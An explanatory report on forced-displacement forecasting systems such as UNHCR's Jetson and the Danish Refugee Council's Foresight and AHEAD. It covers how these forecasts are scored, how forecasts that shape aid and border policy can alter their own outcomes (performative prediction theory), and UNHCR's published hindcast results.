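# Displacement Forecasts That Change Displacement: Systems, Accuracy and Feedback from Aid and Border Policy

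## What displacement forecasts predict and how they can change the result

Displacement forecasting uses statistical and machine-learning models to estimate how many people will have to leave their homes, where they will go and how many will seek asylum in another country. Aid agencies build these models to plan budgets and send help early. Governments, especially in Europe, want them to prepare reception centres and staff borders. But aid, mediation, patrols and asylum rules also affect whether and where people move. A forecast that influences these decisions can therefore change the outcome it predicted, in which case comparing the two no longer cleanly measures the forecast's accuracy.

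### Who counts as displaced, and who counts them

Forced displacement means people leaving home because of conflict, violence, persecution or disaster. Those who stay in their own country are internally displaced people (IDPs), those who cross a border and obtain protection are refugees, and those still waiting for a decision on their claim are asylum-seekers.

The most widely quoted total comes from *Global Trends*, the yearly report of the UN Refugee Agency (UNHCR), which put the number of displaced people at 117.8 million at the end of 2025. This included 68.7 million internally displaced people (IDPs), 35.6 million refugees and others in need of protection under UNHCR's mandate, 9 million asylum-seekers, and 6 million Palestine refugees, for whom a separate UN agency is responsible. These parts add up to slightly more than the total because UNHCR counts displaced Palestine refugees in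 Gaza only once in the total. UNHCR takes its IDP figure from the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre (IDMC), which compiles reports from governments, UN agencies, charities and the press. The total leaves out people displaced by disasters within their own countries, another 13.6 million according to IDMC's *Global Report on Internal Displacement 2026* (2026).

These figures are less precise than they appear. At the end of 2025, 73% of the countries that IDMC monitored for conflict displacement had incomplete or outdated data. In Mozambique, the last full assessment was in March, before fighting between September and November caused more than 235,000 further movements. Afghanistan's most recent assessment dated from July 2023. Forecasts scored against such figures are therefore partly scored against old estimates.

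### Stocks and flows

A stock is how many people are displaced on a given date, and a flow is how many move during a period. The two can change in opposite directions. In 2025, by IDMC's count, conflict caused 32.3 million movements inside countries, nearly 60% more than in 2024, while the stock of people internally displaced by conflict fell by 7%. Returns explain much of this difference, but so does the method of counting. IDMC records every forced move, so a person who flees three times in a year adds three to the flow and at most one to the stock. According to IDMC's *About our data*, it is difficult to tell whether a movement is a person's first, third or fifth. About a third of the conflict movements in 2025 were temporary evacuations from Tehran. Such evacuations can add ten million to a year's flow but barely change the stock counted on 31 December.

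The difference between the stock of displaced people and new displacement matters a great deal for judging forecasts. Suppose an invented country has 10 million displaced people at the start of the year. A forecast that misses the year-end stock by 10% may sound accurate, but it is wrong by about a million people, which is a serious problem for whoever has to feed them. Now suppose that 600,000 people flee during the year and 400,000 of those displaced earlier go home, so the year ends at 10.2 million. A "no change" forecast of 10 million misses by only 200,000, or about 2%, but it includes none of the 600,000 people who newly needed shelter. If returns had equalled departures, its error would have been zero.

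Real stocks behave much like this one, because most of the people in this year's count were also in last year's. UNHCR classes 70% of the refugees under its mandate as living in protracted situations, meaning exile of five years or more. A low percentage error on a stock is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict new displacement.

### Who makes forecasts, and what for

Aid workers made forecasts long before they had machine learning. Drawing on their work at UN Global Pulse, a UN data-science unit, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz (2022) point out in *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people* that field offices constantly make predictions when they plan the coming months and request budgets and supplies. In yearly aid planning, these predictions produce a planning figure, which is the number of displaced people that agencies assume when they write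 a response plan and ask for money. The Danish Refugee Council (hereafter the Council), an aid organisation, built its Foresight model for this kind of planning. According to Migration Data Portal's *Foresight*, the model makes forecasts for whole countries and is intended for the Council's internal strategy and the wider aid sector.

Early local aid needs forecasts that cover shorter periods and smaller areas. Anticipatory action is aid given before a predicted crisis to reduce its harm. It usually depends on a trigger, the forecast level at which an agreed action starts. For this purpose the Council has a second model, AHEAD (Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement), which forecasts three to four months ahead for areas within countries. The World Food Programme says one of its projects uses the same forecasts.

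According to the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA), its DynENet model forecasts asylum applications up to four weeks ahead so that member states can process claims quickly and have reception places ready. Frontex, the EU's border agency, forecasts a year ahead to guide border operations. Bosco, Minora and colleagues (2025) also forecast a year ahead in *Supporting Migration Policies with Forecasts*. They combine machine learning with the judgement of migration experts to predict irregular crossings on five routes into Europe. They designed the method for the forecasting needs of the EU's Pact on Migration and Asylum, a package of laws that took effect in June 2026.

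| System | Owner | Target | Horizon | Area | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson | UNHCR | Internal and cross-border displacement | Weeks to months | Somalia | Launched in 2017; modelling described in a 2022 paper |
| Foresight | The Council | IDPs, refugees and asylum-seekers, by country | 1–3 years | 26 countries | In use; new edition in April 2026 |
| AHEAD | The Council | Conflict displacement within countries | 3–4 months | Parts of seven countries in Africa and Asia | Being set up, after pilots; activations expected in 2026 |
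| DynENet | EUAA | Asylum applications | Up to 4 weeks | EU | Developed; routine use not confirmed |
| Route model | Bosco and colleagues | Irregular border crossings | 1 year | Five routes into Europe | Method published in December 2025 |
| Annual Risk Analysis | Frontex | Main risks on entry to the EU | 1 year | EU external borders | 2026/2027 edition published in June 2026 |

The entries for the two newest editions are based on the Danish Refugee Council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2026* (2026) and Frontex's *Risk Analysis for 2026/2027* (2026). AHEAD's status comes from Anticipation Hub's *Scaling Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement (AHEAD)*. A grant listed in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Danish Refugee Council* (2026) pays for the programme's extension to Nigeria and Colombia. EUAA's *Data Analysis and Research* describes DynENet as a machine-learning system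 that the agency "has developed", but doesn't state whether staff run it routinely. The table leaves out some tools, including EUMigraTool, which came out of an EU-funded research project. Petrova's bachelor's thesis, *How well can machine learning tools for humanitarian forecasting be used...* (2025), describes EUMigraTool as a large model for migration across the EU joined to a smaller simulation for single countries.

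Organisations also make forecasts for reasons other than planning. Angenendt and Koch (2024) report in *Migration forecasting* that the Council and the charity Save the Children openly name fundraising as one reason for building their tools. They also argue that Frontex and EUAA use forecasts to win support for their expansion. So a forecast may influence budgets even where nobody uses it for planning.

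### How to score a forecast

Researchers can test a displacement model with hindcasts or live forecasts. In a hindcast, they train the model on data up to a past date and compare its predictions with what happened next. A live forecast is issued before the outcome is known. Modellers can easily run hundreds of hindcasts, but nobody could have acted on those predictions at the time, so hindcasts measure how accurate a model is when no one responds to it. A model that does well in hindcasts may do less well once agencies and ministries start to act on its forecasts.

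The Council's April 2026 edition forecasts 4.2 million more displaced people by the end of 2027. Free Malaysia Today's *Aid group warns forced displacements to soar by 4.2 million by 2027* (2026) reported this as 4.2 million people driven from their homes, which sounds like a count of new displacements. The figure makes sense only as a net rise in the total number of displaced people, since 5.4 million people fled across borders in 2025 alone. The forecast used data up to the end of 2025, so it didn't include the war that spread through the Middle East in early 2026. UNHCR estimates that the war had temporarily displaced 3.2 million people in Iran by the end of March and about a million in Lebanon by the time of its report, together about as many as the forecast's two-year increase.

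Any score needs a baseline, a simple rule that a model must beat to be useful. "No change" is the obvious choice for a stock. The most common measure of the miss is the mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the miss as a percentage of the true figure. With F for the forecast, A for the actual figure and n for the number of forecasts, it is

(100 / n) × the sum of |F − A| / A.

This measure gives every forecast equal weight, however many people it covers. If a model misses a stock of 10 million by 10% and a stock of 50,000 by 50%, its average error is 30%. The second miss contributes five times as much to the score as the first, even though it amounts to 25,000 people rather than a million. A forecast that is too low also can't be wrong by more than 100%, while one that is too high has no such limit. This gives a modeller who tunes a system to this score some reason to aim low,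 although an aid agency would probably prefer forecasts that err on the high side.

Triggers need a different kind of scoring, based on whether the alarm went off. The possible errors are false alarms, when no crisis follows a warning, and misses, when a crisis occurs without one. Marcucci, Verhulst and Cervantes (2025) explain in *When forecasting and foresight meet data and innovation* that in migration policy, false alarms lead to unwarranted action and wasted resources, while misses lead to too little preparation. Lowering the trigger generally reduces misses but increases false alarms. Anticipatory action also creates a problem that no choice of trigger can remove. If the early aid works and nobody flees, the records look exactly as they would after a false alarm.

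### From forecast to changed outcome

For a forecast to alter its own target and then distort later forecasts, four things have to happen in order:

1. An organisation issues a forecast.
2. Someone relies on it in making a decision, and would have decided differently without it.
3. The decision changes whether, when or where people move.
4. The changed movement enters the records that analysts use to score the forecast and retrain the model.

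One example from aid is Akobo County, in eastern South Sudan, where the Council tested an early version of its approach, combining a model with warning signs chosen by local peace committees. In May 2024 the output reached the agreed trigger, as violent incidents, restrictions on movement and the recruitment of children into armed groups were all rising. The Council responded by starting dialogue between the communities. According to the programme's own account, published by Anticipation Hub, violence fell and people who would have fled stayed at home.

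Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model had predicted 5,000 departures and 1,000 people left. A routine score would show a forecast five times too high, and retraining on that record would reduce the weight the model gives to those warning signs. If dialogue had prevented the other 4,000 departures, the next forecast might then stay below the trigger, no dialogue would take place, and several thousand people could leave. But the tension might also have died down by itself, in which case the model really was wrong. Departure figures alone cannot show which explanation is right. That requires an estimate of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had nobody issued the forecast or acted on it.

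If a one-year forecast shows border crossings doubling on one sea route, governments might send more ships and officers there. Some people would then give up the journey, and others would switch to a second route. By the end of the year, the forecast for the first route would look far too high and the forecast for the second far too low, although both may have been sound when the analysts made them. A forecast that pushes the outcome away from the predicted value in this way is self-defeating. A forecast can also be self-fulfilling, pushing the outcome towards the predicted value, if news of the coming patrols makes people hurry to cross before the ships arrive.

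EU law now makes migration projections a formal input to policy decisions. The European Commission publishes an annual asylum and migration report, which includes a projection for the coming year. It uses the report when deciding which member states are under migratory pressure or at risk of it. Alongside that decision, it proposes the size of a solidarity pool, which is the help that other member states will provide.

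None of this shows that the whole chain operates in practice, and it can break at any point. Angenendt and Koch found that ministries lacked the staff, time and procedures to feed forecasts into policy, and they argue that migration figures often serve to justify decisions politicians have already taken. A forecast used that way does not change the decision. In aid, similarly, Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems* describes a persistent gap between the warning and the pre-agreed action and money that should follow it. Marcucci and colleagues list self-fulfilling predictions among the risks of migration forecasting but had no explicit real-world case among the examples they collected, which they attribute to how new the tools are.

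### When only the count changes

A decision can also change the recorded number without changing how many people move. Food distribution gives uncounted displaced people living with relatives a reason to register. Extra patrols detect crossings that would otherwise have gone unseen. In both cases the recorded figures rise after the forecast, which makes a forecast of an increase look more accurate than it was.

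Border data are especially prone to this feedback. Frontex's *Monitoring and risk analysis* explains that the agency's figures are detections of illegal crossings, that one person may appear several times, and that no EU system can trace people after they cross. The count depends on both how many people try to cross and how hard officers look for them. A government that responds to a high forecast with more patrols may therefore deter some people, which lowers the count, and detect a larger share of the rest, which raises it.

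Aid data have a similar problem, because surveyors go where the emergency is. The International Organization for Migration's displacement surveys are among the main sources for modellers. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz note that the organization had carried out 120 rounds of surveys in Iraq by March 2021, compared with five in the Philippines that dealt specifically with natural disasters. If a forecast draws agencies to a district, it may also draw surveyors, and the data will then show more displacement there than in an identical district without surveyors.

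New counting methods can change refugee figures substantially. After a digital identity check, the figure for Palestine refugees in Lebanon fell from 486,300 registered to 228,300 living there, which UNHCR attributes to the new method. UNHCR also attributes an increase in Bangladesh largely to better biometric enrolment of Rohingya refugees, some of whom had arrived in earlier years.

Asylum applications can also surge without new arrivals. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that nationality and gender alone were enough for Afghan women to qualify as refugees. During 2025 many Afghan women already living in Europe applied again, mainly in Germany, to obtain the stronger status, while first-time applications from Afghans kept falling. EUAA (2026) could tell that new arrivals were not causing the surge because its data separate repeat from first-time applications and because border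 detections did not rise. Such comparisons will be harder for a while because the agency is redesigning its data system to fit the Pact, and it warns that some indicators may not be comparable across the change.

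## Theory: what happens when a forecast alters its own target

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that public forecasts about society defeat themselves. He held that any economic forecast published with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome, so theory and statistics alone could never make such forecasts reliable. Forecasts of nature don't have this problem, since announcing an eclipse does not change when it happens. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the modern theory back to Morgenstern's claim.

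Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes fleeing Moriarty by train. If Holmes plans to travel to Dover, Moriarty will try to catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can foresee that, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. If both men hear a prediction of where Holmes will get off, Holmes has a reason to make it false.

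### Can a published forecast come true?

The first formal replies came in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which do not affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public prediction can still come true. They studied prices, while Herbert Simon, in a paper that year, studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading or the trailing candidate. All three concluded that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome responds continuously to the prediction.

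Let F be a forecast of arrivals at a border, and let R(F) be the number who actually arrive once people and governments have reacted to F. Arrivals can't fall below zero or rise above some maximum M. R is continuous if a small change in the forecast never makes arrivals jump. The argument then takes one line:

R(F) − F is zero or more at F = 0 and zero or less at F = M, so it equals zero somewhere in between.

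At that value R(F) = F, and the forecast comes true after everyone has reacted to it. Mathematicians call this value a fixed point.

This proves that a correct forecast exists, but it doesn't help anyone find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that each level of belief has a different fixed point. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) also narrowed the result. It modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg's own restatement, *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), claims only that at least one correct prediction exists "conceptually"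 in most self-defeating cases.

John Barrow of the University of Sussex objected that Simon's theorem doesn't apply to discrete things such as choices. This matters little for a forecast of thousands of arrivals, provided people decide separately. If raising the forecast by one person changes arrivals by only a few people, some whole-number forecast will be right to within a few people. The objection is much stronger when one decision, such as closing a border, changes arrivals by thousands at once.

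How people respond to each other also matters. In Palacio-Vera's model, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like a traveller who avoids the route that others are likely to take. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like a family that flees because it expects its neighbours to flee. Palacio-Vera finds that if hermits form a significant share of the group, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. In a group of trackers, a forecast that everyone believes can come true even where no correct private forecast was possible. A bank run works like this, and a rumour that a town is about to empty might too.

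### What happens when analysts retrain

A correct forecast may exist without analysts ever reaching it through ordinary updating. Suppose that

arrivals = 10,000 + b × F.

Here F is the published forecast, 10,000 is the number of people who would come if the forecast had no effect, and b is the change in arrivals for each additional person in the forecast. The values of b below are invented. b could be negative if a government adds patrols when the forecast is high, and positive if news of a coming closure makes people hurry. In the year before the first forecast, 10,000 people arrive. Each year after that, analysts retrain the model on the latest year's data, which in a model this simple means forecasting the same number of arrivals as last year.

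| Forecast for | b = −0.5 | b = −1.2 | b = +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Year 2 | 5,000 | 0 | 13,000 |
| Year 3 | 7,500 | 10,000 | 13,900 |
| Year 4 | 6,250 | 0 | 14,170 |
| Year 5 | 6,875 | 10,000 | 14,251 |
| Forecast that would come true | 6,667 | 4,545 | 14,286 |

With b = −0.5, the forecast swings above and below 6,667 and settles there. With b = +0.3, it climbs to about 14,286. With b = −1.2, a forecast of 10,000 would imply −2,000 arrivals, and since arrivals can't be negative, nobody comes. The next forecast is therefore zero, the government relaxes, and 10,000 people arrive. The cycle repeats indefinitely, although a forecast of 4,545 would have been correct in any year.

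Hindcasting would lead us to choose the wrong forecast here. On data from before the first forecast, 10,000 is exactly right and 6,667 is a third too low. But with b = −0.5, publishing a forecast of 10,000 leads to 5,000 arrivals, which makes the forecast 100% too high, while a published forecast of 6,667 is accurate because it leads to 6,667 arrivals.

Slower updating sometimes stops the cycle. If the analysts forecast the average of all past years, the forecasts for b = −1.2 run 10,000, 5,000, 4,667 and 4,600, and approach 4,545. But a model that gives old years so much weight will also be slow to respond to a new war. Averaging doesn't help when b is above 1, because each increase in the forecast then brings an even larger increase in arrivals.

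### The general theory

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this reasoning to machine-learning models. Their framework uses the following terms:

- θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- z is one observation, for example the conditions in a district in one month together with the number of people who then fled.
- ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, a penalty for the error that model θ makes on observation z. A common choice is the square of the miss.
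- D(θ) is the distribution of observations that results when people use model θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes a single distribution that stays the same whichever model is in use.
- E is the average over observations.

The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A performatively optimal model, θ_PO, has the lowest performative risk of all available models. Finding it requires evaluating each model on the data that would result from using that model. A model, θ_PS, is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on data drawn from D(θ_PS). Analysts who retrain a stable model on the data it produced get the same model back.

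Retraining goes from one model, θ_t, to the next, θ_(t+1), by choosing the parameters with the lowest average loss on data drawn from D(θ_t). Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

The sensitivity ε limits how much the data change in response to the model. If two models' parameters differ by some distance, the data distributions they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. The difference between two distributions is the average distance the observations would have to move to turn one into the other. The other two constants describe the loss. β caps how quickly its slope changes as the parameters or the data change. γ, which must be above zero, is its minimum curvature, so a high γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best parameters. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model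 by at most εβ/γ.

In the arrivals example, θ is the single number F and the loss is the squared error. Both β and γ then equal 2, and ε equals |b|, so the condition becomes |b| < 1. This is why the forecasts settle when b is −0.5 or +0.3 but not when it is −1.2. With b = −0.5, the forecast's distance from 6,667 halves every year.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one assumption is missing. If the loss has no curvature, for instance, the model's parameter can jump between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the world reacts. These results assume unlimited data after each round. With limited data, their guarantee requires the reaction to be less than half as strong as the limit for unlimited data, and the model only gets close to the stable point.

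Stable and optimal models generally differ, but the gap is small when reactions are weak. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the distance between θ_PS and θ_PO is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how quickly the loss changes as the data change. In the arrivals example, the two models coincide if the forecast shifts only the average number of arrivals, not the spread around it.

### Why an accurate forecast can still be a bad one

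Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin to show that stable and optimal forecasts can differ. To adapt it to displacement, with numbers added for illustration, suppose that dangerous districts have a 70% chance of mass flight and safer ones 30%. Forecasts also influence people, so the real chance rises by two percentage points for every ten that the forecast is above 50%, and falls by two for every ten that it is below.

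The stable forecasts are 75% and 25%, and both match the true chances exactly. But the forecasts with the lowest average squared error are about 83% and 17%. They overstate the danger in the dangerous districts, where the true chance becomes 77%, and understate it in the safer ones. They score better because they push events closer to certainty, and near-certain events are easier to predict. A modeller who minimises this error alone would therefore exaggerate, and slightly more of the dangerous districts would empty.

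Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower performative risk. A forecaster can learn, by predicting current conditions better, or steer, by changing conditions so that they become easier to predict. A hypothetical border agency that forecast 5,000 crossings and then adjusted its patrols until it had counted 5,000 would have a perfect score without having learned anything about migration.

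Calibration doesn't solve this problem. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the cases given a 70% chance, the event happens 70% of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that a forecaster can always learn to be calibrated, even if outcomes change abruptly in response to the forecast. The forecaster publishes a forecast, observes the outcome, and chooses each new forecast so that past errors tend to cancel out. After n rounds, the forecaster picks at random among the rules it has used, and the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

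The same paper shows that calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. Suppose, for example, that the true chance of a town being evacuated is always one percentage point above the published forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it when the forecast is higher. No single forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster who picks at random between 50% and a value just above it is calibrated on average because the errors cancel. About half the towns are then evacuated, and the forecasts don't help predict which ones.

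The average squared error of this calibrated rule is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Always forecasting 0% has an error of only 0.01, because just one town in a hundred then empties. Always forecasting 100% has the same error, but 99 towns in a hundred empty. The two rules are equally accurate, although almost everyone would prefer the one under which people stay safely at home.

Even in the arrivals example, the more accurate forecast can lead to the worse outcome. Suppose that the 10,000 are people who would otherwise have to flee, and that b = −0.5 because aid agencies send more help when the forecast is higher. If the published forecast is 6,667, it is exactly right, and 6,667 people flee. If it is 10,000, it is wrong by 5,000, but only 5,000 people flee, 1,667 fewer. If the number fell because patrols trapped people in a war zone, however, the lower number would be the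 worse outcome. The value of b is the same in both cases, so the formula can't show whether the reaction helped anyone.

Kim and Perdomo, in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022), trace the difficulty to the choice of loss function. A loss function can reward accuracy, good outcomes or both, and these can be very different goals. For example, an aid agency could penalise both the number of people displaced and the forecast's error. It would then need to decide how much weight to give displacement relative to accuracy, which is more a moral question than a statistical one.

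Deliberately publishing 10,000 would also have a drawback: once ministries notice that the forecasts are always too high, they may discount them, which changes R. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a related dispute between an "appraisal" view, which treats a forecast's influence as potentially useful, and a "mitigation" view, which tries to model the influence and counteract it. Khosrowi, a philosopher cited in the paper, accepts neither, because using forecasts to steer outcomes can undermine their credibility, while cancelling out their influence may lose the benefits. The mitigation view seems especially hard to defend for early aid, since the forecast is made to change what happens.

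### Triggers break the smooth theory

Most of these convergence results require outcomes to change smoothly with the forecast, but anticipatory action often has a trigger, a forecast level at which aid is released. Suppose that an agency sends cash whenever the forecast reaches 8,000 displaced people, and that the cash cuts displacement from 10,000 to 4,000. Then 4,000 people flee if the forecast is 8,000 or more, and 10,000 flee if it is lower, so no forecast can come true. If analysts retrain the model each year on the latest year's data, its forecasts will alternate between 10,000 and 4,000. Perdomo and colleagues give a similarly simple example in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

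Perdomo points to the same problem in American schools, where counsellors often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed level. The 2025 result still applies here, but only because it allows random forecasts. In the cash example, the agency could randomly publish a figure just above 8,000 a third of the time and just below it otherwise. The average forecast and the average outcome would then both be about 8,000, but every forecast would be wrong, by about 4,000 when the agency sends cash and by about 2,000 when it doesn't. Chance would also decide which districts got help.

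A simple comparison of the cases above and below the trigger would expose these errors. The random rule passes Perdomo's calibration tests only because those tests vary smoothly with the forecast. They can hardly distinguish a forecast of 7,999 from one of 8,001, even though that difference determines whether people receive cash.

### Where displacement fits the assumptions badly

Displacement forecasts such as Foresight and the EU's route models predict totals, so in that respect they resemble the models of the 1950s more than modern machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the newer theory mainly concerns predictions about individuals, such as whether a borrower will default, while in economics a single central forecast could move the whole economy. People planning to flee may never see the displacement totals, so much of the forecasts' effect would have to come through decisions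 by officials and aid agencies.

The response R is also largely unknown. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, classify problems by how much the forecaster knows about R. A forecaster who can simulate R in enough detail can retrain inside the simulation as often as needed without harming anyone. One who can't can still check whether a model is stable, because that only requires data collected while that model is in use. Checking whether a model is optimal is much harder, because it requires knowing what would have happened under every other model.

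To simulate R for displacement, analysts would have to predict how the people who flee, ministries, smugglers and armed groups react. They can't work this out from past totals alone. Suppose that they forecast 10,000 arrivals and 5,000 people come. This fits b = −0.5, but it also fits b = 0 if a ceasefire halved the number of people who needed to leave. If the next forecast is 5,000, then 7,500 people will come in the first case and 5,000 in the second. To tell these cases apart, analysts need at least a record of each forecast and its outcome, and it is easier if the forecasts vary partly at random.

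Fybish and Susnjak, who reviewed 84 works, call these causes exogenous and endogenous. An exogenous shift, such as a ceasefire, would have happened without the model, while an endogenous shift results from the model's use. Retraining treats both the same way. This makes sense after a ceasefire that holds, but it is a mistake if early action produced the fall, as it may have in Akobo. Fybish and Susnjak propose that organisations rate a model by how strongly it influences its target and how severe the consequences are, and then choose how much human or technical control it needs. A displacement forecast could rank high on severity even if nobody has measured its influence.

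Kehrenberg and colleagues also stress that the basic theory assumes the world responds to each model as if it were the first one anyone had used. But displacement depends on what happened before. Someone who fled last year may still be away this year, smugglers remember which routes were closed, and a fence stays up after the forecast falls. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions in which past deployments affect the present. Retraining has still been proved to converge in some of these, but only under further conditions on how strongly the world reacts.

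Even where retraining converges, it may take too long. With b = −0.5, an annual forecast that starts at 10,000 needs six more years to come within 1% of its stable value. With b = −0.9, it needs 43. The other causes of displacement would have to stay constant throughout. The EUAA's four-week model could go through more rounds of retraining in the same time, but new asylum rules or a new war could still arrive long before it settled.

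There may also be several forecasters and several decision-makers. Suppose that two agencies forecast the same arrivals, and that governments respond to each forecast with b = −0.6. If only one agency published, its forecasts would settle at 6,250, but if both publish and retrain on the same data, their effects add up to −1.2 and both forecasts swing between 10,000 and zero. Each agency might test its own influence, find it below 1 in magnitude, and not know why its model keeps failing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite research on several decision-makers who share the same data, in which retraining can still converge under suitable conditions, but the agencies could check those conditions only if they knew about each other's influence.

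A forecaster's influence depends on who listens. Morgenstern distinguished a monopoly forecast from several competing ones, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review a measure called performative power, which is the largest average change that a forecaster could cause in people's data by acting differently. A forecaster with zero performative power can only learn from the data because it cannot change them. On this reasoning, the projection that the European Commission must publish under EU asylum law could have more effect than a charity's forecast of the same arrivals, even if the charity's is more accurate.

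## Tests on past data: UNHCR's models

UNHCR has published hindcasts for three forecasting systems. Jetson predicts arrivals in the regions of Somalia, a second model rates each country's risk of producing many refugees, and CLIFDEW-GRID predicts how many people will flee from each square on a map of Africa.

### Jetson: monthly arrivals in Somalia

In 2011 a drought sent so many people to the Dollo Ado refugee camps in Ethiopia that staff spent a year's budget for nutritional screening and protection within a few months. When drought returned in 2017, field teams asked UNHCR for a way to predict arrivals, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Project Jetson predicting migration patterns during the Somali conflict*. UNHCR launched Jetson that May. A University of Notre Dame case study describes an earlier UNHCR project, the European Winter Cell, as the blueprint for Jetson's data sharing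 and prediction models. UNHCR does not appear to have published accuracy figures for the Winter Cell.

Jetson's first inputs came from field research, which produced a list of ten variables, according to Migration Data Portal's *Project Jetson*. By 2022 the inputs included conflict events and deaths, wages, rainfall, river levels, disease, past arrivals and market prices, including the price of local goats. Goat prices could give early warning because families who are preparing to leave, or who have run out of pasture, sell animals they can't take along or feed. If many sell at once, the price falls before anyone reaches a camp. But prices can also fall for other reasons, such as a drop in exports, and Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz give no figure for how much goat prices improved the forecasts.

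They tested models that predict how many displaced people will arrive in each of Somalia's 18 regions in a given month, including people who move within a region. They trained the models on data from January 2011 to December 2018 and tested them on the months up to August 2020. They measured accuracy by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. Arrivals averaged 3,255 per region per month in the data they scored.

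| Method | Error, 1 month ahead | Error, 3 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (a simple neural network) | 6,288 | 6,669 |
| Ridge regression | 6,389 | 7,015 |
| Average of all past months | 6,437 | 6,512 |
| Random forest | 6,471 | 6,754 |
| LSTM (a neural network with a memory) | 6,555 | 7,195 |
| Same as 12 months earlier | 8,487 | 8,537 |
| Same as last month | 8,594 | – |

Across all eight machine-learning models, the root mean square error ranged from 6,288 to 7,853, roughly twice the average number of arrivals. The typical miss may have been much smaller, because squaring gives a few huge misses most of the weight. For example, if 99 forecasts miss by 1,000 people and one misses by 60,000, the average miss is 1,590 but the root mean square error is 6,082. In the Somali data, the largest monthly figure for a region was 76,267, which is large enough for a miss of that size.

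The models' apparent accuracy depends heavily on the baseline they are compared with. One month ahead, the perceptron's error was 27% lower than the error from repeating last month's arrivals, but only 2% lower than the error from using the average of all past months. Three months ahead, that average beat every machine-learning model. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz found this because they tried 70 baselines, far more than most comparable studies. They also point out that the most relevant baseline would be the guess field staff would have made without a model, but aid organisations rarely record those guesses.

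The models generally underestimated sudden surges, even in the data used to train them. The LSTM came closer on the training data, but mainly by memorising it. Its error was 1,377 there and 6,555 on new data. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz still prefer machine learning because an average of past values can never predict anything unusual. That is a good reason to keep working on such models, but their test gives little evidence that the models can make those predictions yet.

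The data also left out some of the places where people were most likely to be fleeing. The arrival figures come from observers at checkpoints and camps, who can't always reach areas of fighting. A month with no recorded arrivals might mean that nobody came or that nobody was there to count, so the researchers treated all such months as missing. Sanaag had the largest gaps, with 53% of its months missing. The researchers compared the models only where earlier data were fairly complete, so the scores give little evidence of how Jetson would perform when a new war drives the observers out.

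These results are hard to reconcile with the "75% to 99% accuracy" that UNHCR advertised in 2019 on *Project Jetson*, the system's public website. UNHCR does not define accuracy on the site, but explains that it chose models partly by how closely they fitted historical data, a test that the LSTM would have passed easily. Alongside the project's code, UNHCR warned readers that they relied on the predictions at their own risk.

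Jetson is probably no longer in use. UN Global Pulse helped extend its forecasts from one month ahead to three, but in January 2022 Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz still wanted to improve the new models before deploying them. Jetson's website is now in UNHCR's web archive. UNHCR's *Climate and Displacement Workshop*, a summary of a November 2025 meeting, describes a newer tool for forecasting displacement by floods in Somalia and doesn't mention Jetson. UNHCR does not seem to have announced that the project ended or explained why.

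### Which countries will see a sudden increase

UNHCR's next model predicts a category of risk for each country instead of a number of people. Henningsen (2025), in *An Early Warning Model for Forced Displacement*, sorts each month in each country into one of three classes: a sudden increase in refugees and asylum-seekers leaving the country, a continuing high outflow, or no significant outflow. An outflow is significant if it exceeds a threshold, which Henningsen sets in turn at the monthly equivalent of 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 people a year. A month counts as a sudden increase if a statistical test finds an upward break in the country's series and the outflow is above the threshold.

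The data cover 219 countries from January 2020 to October 2024. Henningsen combines 95 variables on conflict, the economy, politics, population and natural hazards into five, and adds no separate measure of aid or border policy. The model uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It estimates the probability of each class one, three and six months ahead. Because people often flee soon after violence starts, the model uses another model's forecast of conflict for the target month, so errors in that forecast carry over into the displacement forecast.

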